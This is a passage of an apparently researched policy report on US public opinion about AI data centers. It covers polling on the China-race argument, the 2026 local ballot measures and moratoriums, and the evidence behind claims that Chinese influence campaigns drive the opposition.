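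The center concludes that opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts", but the facts it gave voters were one-sided. For example, it told them that many facilities reuse their water for up to ten years, but didn't mention any that use a lot of water. Outside the poll, voters also hear from neighbors who oppose a project.

### What a randomized test would show

A researcher can measure the China argument's effect without asking people what changed their minds. The researcher randomly picks half of a sample to read the argument, gives the other half an unrelated text, and then asks everyone the same question about data centers. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise be alike, so any difference in support larger than chance would produce comes from the argument.

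Such tests need a lot of people. If 30% of 1,000 people in one group support a data center and 34% of 1,000 in the other do, the four-point difference is about as large as chance alone could produce. A good test would also include a third group that reads the China argument with the obvious reply that the developer will probably build in another state. It would ask about national policy and a local project separately, and it would question people again a few weeks later, since the effect of a single message often fades.

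No one seems to have published a test like this on data centers and China. The National Security Institute has come close, collecting more than 7,300 survey responses since June 2026 and running a randomized experiment on which kinds of local investment people want from developers. But its published experiments cover investments and comparisons with other facilities, not the race with China.

The closest test of race arguments is an older experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Researchers randomly assigned Americans to different arguments about an AI arms race between the United States and China, including a nationalist argument in the form of a short news article. Everyone, including people who got no article, first read that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore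 compare arguments about a race, but it could not show the effect of raising the idea with people who would not otherwise have thought about it. It also described weapons, surveillance and propaganda, which are very different from a data center that might raise someone's electric bill.

Climate policy offers a parallel, because campaigners have long tried to win over skeptics by calling climate change a threat to national security. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* describes the results of earlier experiments on this as inconsistent and, to some, disappointing. It attributes this to researchers defining national security too loosely, so it tests global instability, local threats and energy security separately. The China argument could have the same problem, since it may refer to military power, commercial leadership or the privacy of someone's photos. Finding no effect for one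 of these would not rule out an effect for the others.

No one has yet run such a test, so it is not known whether the China argument persuades voters. The surveys show no majority support for building data centers, even among people who had heard the argument just before answering.

### Bailouts, guarantees and public ownership

Pollsters have asked much less about public money. Despite the row over Sarah Friar's remark in November 2025, none seems to have published a question on whether the government should guarantee loans for AI data centers or rescue an AI company that fails. The existing evidence covers electricity costs and shares.

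Voters want the companies to pay for the electricity they need. Several large developers signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" with the White House on March 4, 2026, promising to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 56% supported the pledge and 14% opposed it, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Only 9% had heard about the signing. These results are weak evidence that the same voters oppose loan guarantees, because a guarantee doesn't appear on anyone's monthly bill. But one participant in Third Way's group did express distrust of public support for the companies, saying, "We end up paying for their corporate welfare."

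Public ownership is more popular. Verasight asked about Sanders's bill to put 50% of AI companies' stock in a public fund. In a small randomized test, half of the sample read that Sanders had proposed the bill, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. That difference is about as large as chance could produce, so the name may not have mattered overall.

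The name may have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Among Democrats, 82% supported the version without a name.

These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold the view. The question had no "not sure" option, and only 21% to 24% strongly supported the proposal. In the same survey, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to answer. The question about shares also left out how the owners might be compensated and what would happen to the fund if AI stocks fell.

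Polls on the government's stake in Intel show how much wording matters. Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed 1,000 voters that August, when the deal was new. Only 23% thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, but 43% favored the Intel deal and 38% opposed it. Some people evidently liked the deal even though they disliked the general idea. Still, voters wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%.

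PUP Research, which polled 600 people online that month, said the results showed bipartisan support for the administration's "efforts to level the playing field with China" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). But people can like a government stake because they expect a profit, want to save a large employer or trust the president, and approval alone doesn't show which. A pollster could test whether the China argument raises support by asking half of a sample whether the government should guarantee loans for AI data centers, and the other half whether it should do so to stay ahead of China. The pollster would need to tell both halves that taxpayers bear the risk.

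## Local votes, advertising and the claim that China is behind the opposition

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. These voters, in dozens of towns, were deciding on actual rules and sites, while poll respondents are asked about data centers that may never be built.

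### What voters decided

CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). It described them all as restrictions on construction, but 13 would have permitted or endorsed data centers. Bonatesta sorts the measures by type.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
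| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or another step toward a particular project | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data center development. Nine of the measures were only advisory and others just added conditions, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing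 that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

The places that voted were not typical of the country. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported that 31 of the 38 measures then planned for the year came from citizens' petitions. People collect signatures where a project has angered them, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in towns where nobody petitioned. Still, petitioners on data centers almost never lost, although petitioners on other subjects often do.

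Voters had decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centers. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote before the city grants a developer more than $10 million in tax incentives, Fox News reported. The developer Vantage had announced a $15 billion campus there with OpenAI and Oracle. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently, and only another public vote can lift the ban. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

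The industry did better on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). Neither of the two measures let voters decide whether the data center should exist (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Including these two, voters had decided 49 measures by December 5 and favored data centers in three.

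### Moratoriums

A town council can usually adopt a moratorium faster than residents can organize a vote. Seattle prohibited new data centers for a year, according to *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash* (Eastman, 2026). By September, at least 300 communities had some kind of moratorium or ban. In Hollis, Maine, where residents vote on December 8, the town board lowered the size threshold for a proposed 180-day moratorium from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on December 15 whether to prohibit data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

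State moratoriums matter more than local ones because developers can't avoid them by moving to the next county. In June, New York's legislature was preparing a one-year moratorium on certain data centers, and the state has since halted permits for large ones. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

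A six-month pause is short compared with the two years it takes to build a large data center, and it gives a town time to write rules on noise and water. It does more harm if the council keeps renewing it, because a developer can't tell whether or when it can start building.

### The campaign in Harwood

The roughly 819 residents of Harwood learned in August 2025 that a Texas company, Applied Digital, wanted to build a data center there. The city council approved it the next month. The two planned buildings would need 280 megawatts, nearly as much power as Colossus used in early 2025.

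Some residents felt the council had rushed the decision and formed a group called Voices of Harwood. They put a city charter amendment on the November ballot. It would have required the city to get an independent technical review, hold a public hearing and explain its decision in writing for future large projects of any kind. Applied Digital's project would have gone ahead either way, as Greenwood explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026).

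Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city and could burden other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against the amendment. Michael Swartz of Voices of Harwood complained that the ballot summary had been rewritten to make the proposal sound more burdensome, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The amendment lost 325 to 105.

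These arguments were about cost and local control, and China seems to have played no part in them. Hankey objected to calling the vote a referendum on data centers. The industry's only win on November 3 was therefore a decision not to add a review process in a town that already had its data center.

### What the industry tells voters

HMC StratCap, the developer in Monterey Park, withdrew in March and stayed out of the campaign over the ban, and the measure had no formal opposition, Governing reported. After the vote, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, complained that the city now looked closed for business. It spoke of lost economic development, an argument that could be made for many kinds of commercial projects.

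Larger companies have bought advertising. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that Meta had spent $6.4 million in the last two months of 2025 on television commercials about its data centers. One showed the jobs a data center had brought to Altoona, Iowa. In August, Axios reported on a further industry campaign in battleground states. The fund Leading the Future has commitments of more than $100 million, but it supports candidates rather than particular data centers.

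Companies seem to talk about China mostly to officials in Washington, and about jobs and taxes to the towns where they build. This would be sensible, since voters polled by the Rainey Center rated jobs and lower property taxes above the race with China. It also makes sense on the merits, because a town can check whether the promised jobs arrive.

One developer did bring up China in a local dispute, but to accuse his opponents. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is the lead investor in the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center development in Box Elder County, Utah. Hundreds of people protested when the county approved it in May 2026, saying it had not properly consulted them. O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards,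 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit.

Despite the accusation, Utah's Senate president, J. Stuart Adams, a Republican, called for a much smaller development, and O'Leary agreed to shrink the project.

### The request to the FBI

O'Leary had used a graphic from a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes cryptocurrency. The same report soon reached Congress. On June 4, three House Republicans, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio, wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and the president's science advisers, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. They asked for a briefing on how the administration was investigating foreign campaigns against data centers.

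They claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for the opposition. They cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and one by Power The Future, a right-leaning energy group that alleged billionaires with foreign ties were paying for the opposition through a network of nonprofits. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, points out that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. Both reports relied on funding links, similar messages and shared ideology.

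Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had already said in May that some of the opposition came from foreign "dark money", meaning money from hidden donors. But when reporters asked Trump on the day of the letter if he worried that China was funding the movement, he said no. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums, called the letter's claims disingenuous and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution.

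On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas also asked the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026, *Cotton to DOJ*). Republicans wrote to the department again in July, and in September two House members urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). On December 3, Representative Pat Fallon of Texas asked the Justice Department about opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*). No government agency appears to have published evidence that China is behind the opposition.

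### Repeating a complaint, paying for a campaign and causing the opposition

The accusation combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **A foreign account repeats a local complaint.** To show this, an investigator has to trace the account to a foreign operator.
- **Foreign money pays for a campaign.** This takes a record of payments from a foreign source to a group that works against data centers.
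- **Foreign activity causes the opposition.** This is true only if the opposition would be much smaller without the posts or the money. A researcher could look for faster growth in places that the posts or the money reached.

There is good evidence for the first. On June 10, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to China that used ChatGPT to write posts about American policy. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that one operation, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and comics about data centers. OpenAI wants more data centers, so it had a reason to make the operation sound serious. But its investigator Ben Nimmo described a foreign operation joining "a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate", and CyberScoop found little sign that the posts had reached many people outside the operation's own network.

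In August, the social network X reported a larger operation. It identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, a set of accounts that one operator runs automatically. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. A researcher at Clemson University then checked the accounts and found that most had received no engagement, according to Stan's *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (2026). X also has an interest in the subject, since its owner, Elon Musk, builds data centers through xAI.

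The posts are weak evidence that Beijing considers American data centers important enough to stop, though some supporters take them as proof. The operators OpenAI caught also wrote about tariffs, and people who want to divide Americans will use whatever Americans are arguing about. If Beijing thought stopping data centers would decide the AI race, it would probably have assigned more than 0.1% of a bot farm to the job. Investigators may have missed other operations, though, so these numbers are a minimum.

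*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, followed the data center debate for a year and found no organized or large-scale foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts that use AI-generated faces and comment on many subjects. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported in June that independent researchers had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

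The evidence about money is harder to judge. Cotton's request centered on Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur living in Shanghai. In *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, Nomani (2026) names him as the alleged funder of the campaign. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds small American groups such as the antiwar organization CodePink. Some of these groups have turned to data centers and helped block them in one or two places. Masley often defends data centers against environmental criticism, so this skepticism about China's role does not come from an ally of the opponents.

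So the second claim may be partly true, depending on what counts as foreign money. An American's donation is not foreign just because the donor lives in Shanghai. A donor's sympathy for Beijing does not show that the Chinese government is paying, and neither does a gift from a Swiss or British billionaire. Several groups that the Bitcoin Policy Institute named have denied receiving Chinese money. An investigation with access to bank records could settle some of this, so the lawmakers' request was not unreasonable in itself.

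The third claim has almost no support. Nobody has shown that opposition grew faster where people saw Chinese posts, and hardly anyone saw the posts that investigators found. In most of the towns that voted, residents put the question on the ballot themselves. In Clarksville, for example, opponents collected 425 signatures for each measure. A few paid organizers might still change the result of a close zoning vote in a single county, but one or two projects can't account for the results in 40 contests or for the hundreds of moratoriums.

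Even proof of foreign funding would not answer the residents' complaints. A complaint that a data center raises a county's electricity bills can be true even if Chinese bots repeat it. Richards argues that the accusation is attractive because it makes dissent easier to dismiss. Republicans have made similar accusations against environmental groups for years, and the groups have repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

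### Why the opposition crosses party lines

The accusation also fits poorly with who the opponents are. The headline of *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) puts the share of data center opposition "headed by Republicans" at 55%. The figure appears to come from a 2025 Data Center Watch study of elected officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts. About 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats.

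If that is the source, the headline overstates it. The study counted officials who took a position, and many of them probably joined a campaign that residents were already leading. Developers also look for cheap land, often in rural areas that elect Republicans, so a Republican majority among the officials may only reflect where the projects are. In polls, opposition is higher among Democratic voters. The figure still shows that many Republican officials have opposed projects in their own districts.

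Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among those worried about rising electricity rates. In the August 2026 primaries, a Republican won a county nomination near Festus, Missouri, after criticizing how officials had communicated about a $6 billion data center. The candidate beat several Republicans who had said nothing on record about the project, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

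Democrats campaigned on data centers before the November election. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which Good Jobs First now expects to cost $3.3 billion. These victories are weaker evidence than the ballot measures, because Democrats gained seats across the country and voters choose a senator for many reasons.

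People oppose data centers for different reasons. A rancher may want to keep the land quiet, while a conservative taxpayer may object to a tax break for Amazon. In Memphis, Black residents challenged the pollution from Musk's xAI site as part of a much older dispute about who has to live beside heavy industry. Neighbors who vote differently still pay the same utility, and Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door.

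### A national benefit and a local cost

As a hypothetical example, a data center might be worth $1 billion to the country and cost a town of 10,000 people $10 million in noise, traffic and higher bills. The benefit is a hundred times the cost, but spread over 340 million Americans it comes to about $3 each, while each resident of the town loses $1,000. A resident can therefore accept that the data center is good for America and still vote against it.

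Supporters of the data center use the China argument to persuade this resident that the national benefit is bigger. If competition with China makes the data center worth $10 billion, the resident's share rises to $30, which is still far below $1,000. People accept sacrifices for their country, especially in wartime, but usually when they think their sacrifice matters and others are making one too. Neither is clearly true here, since the developer can probably build in another county and the owners expect a profit.

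If every town reasons this way, the country loses a benefit worth far more than the local costs. The obvious solution is for the developer to compensate the town. In the example, a payment of $12 million would leave residents better off and use little more than 1% of the national benefit. If no developer would pay that much, the data center may be worth less than its supporters think, or its benefits may go mostly to people who aren't paying for it.

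Companies have begun to make such offers. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay its full local property taxes without asking for reductions, and to cover the cost of the electricity its data centers use. Clarksville's arrangement includes payments in lieu of taxes. In such deals, a city typically owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, which makes agreed payments instead of paying property tax. The company, not the city, normally has to repay any bonds issued for the project. The payments are usually smaller than the tax would have been, so the arrangement is better described as a partial tax break than as compensation.

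Money doesn't always win people over, as the refusal in DeForest, Wisconsin, showed. It may also go to the wrong people. A city can spend it on a new school while a family living beside the generators, just outside the city limits, gets nothing. A developer could instead pay nearby households directly or take a fixed amount off their electricity bills. A council would find it harder to divert that money.

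Residents also have to trust the company to keep paying. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires developers of the largest data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Sarah Friar had suggested a guarantee in the other direction, with the public backing the industry's debts.
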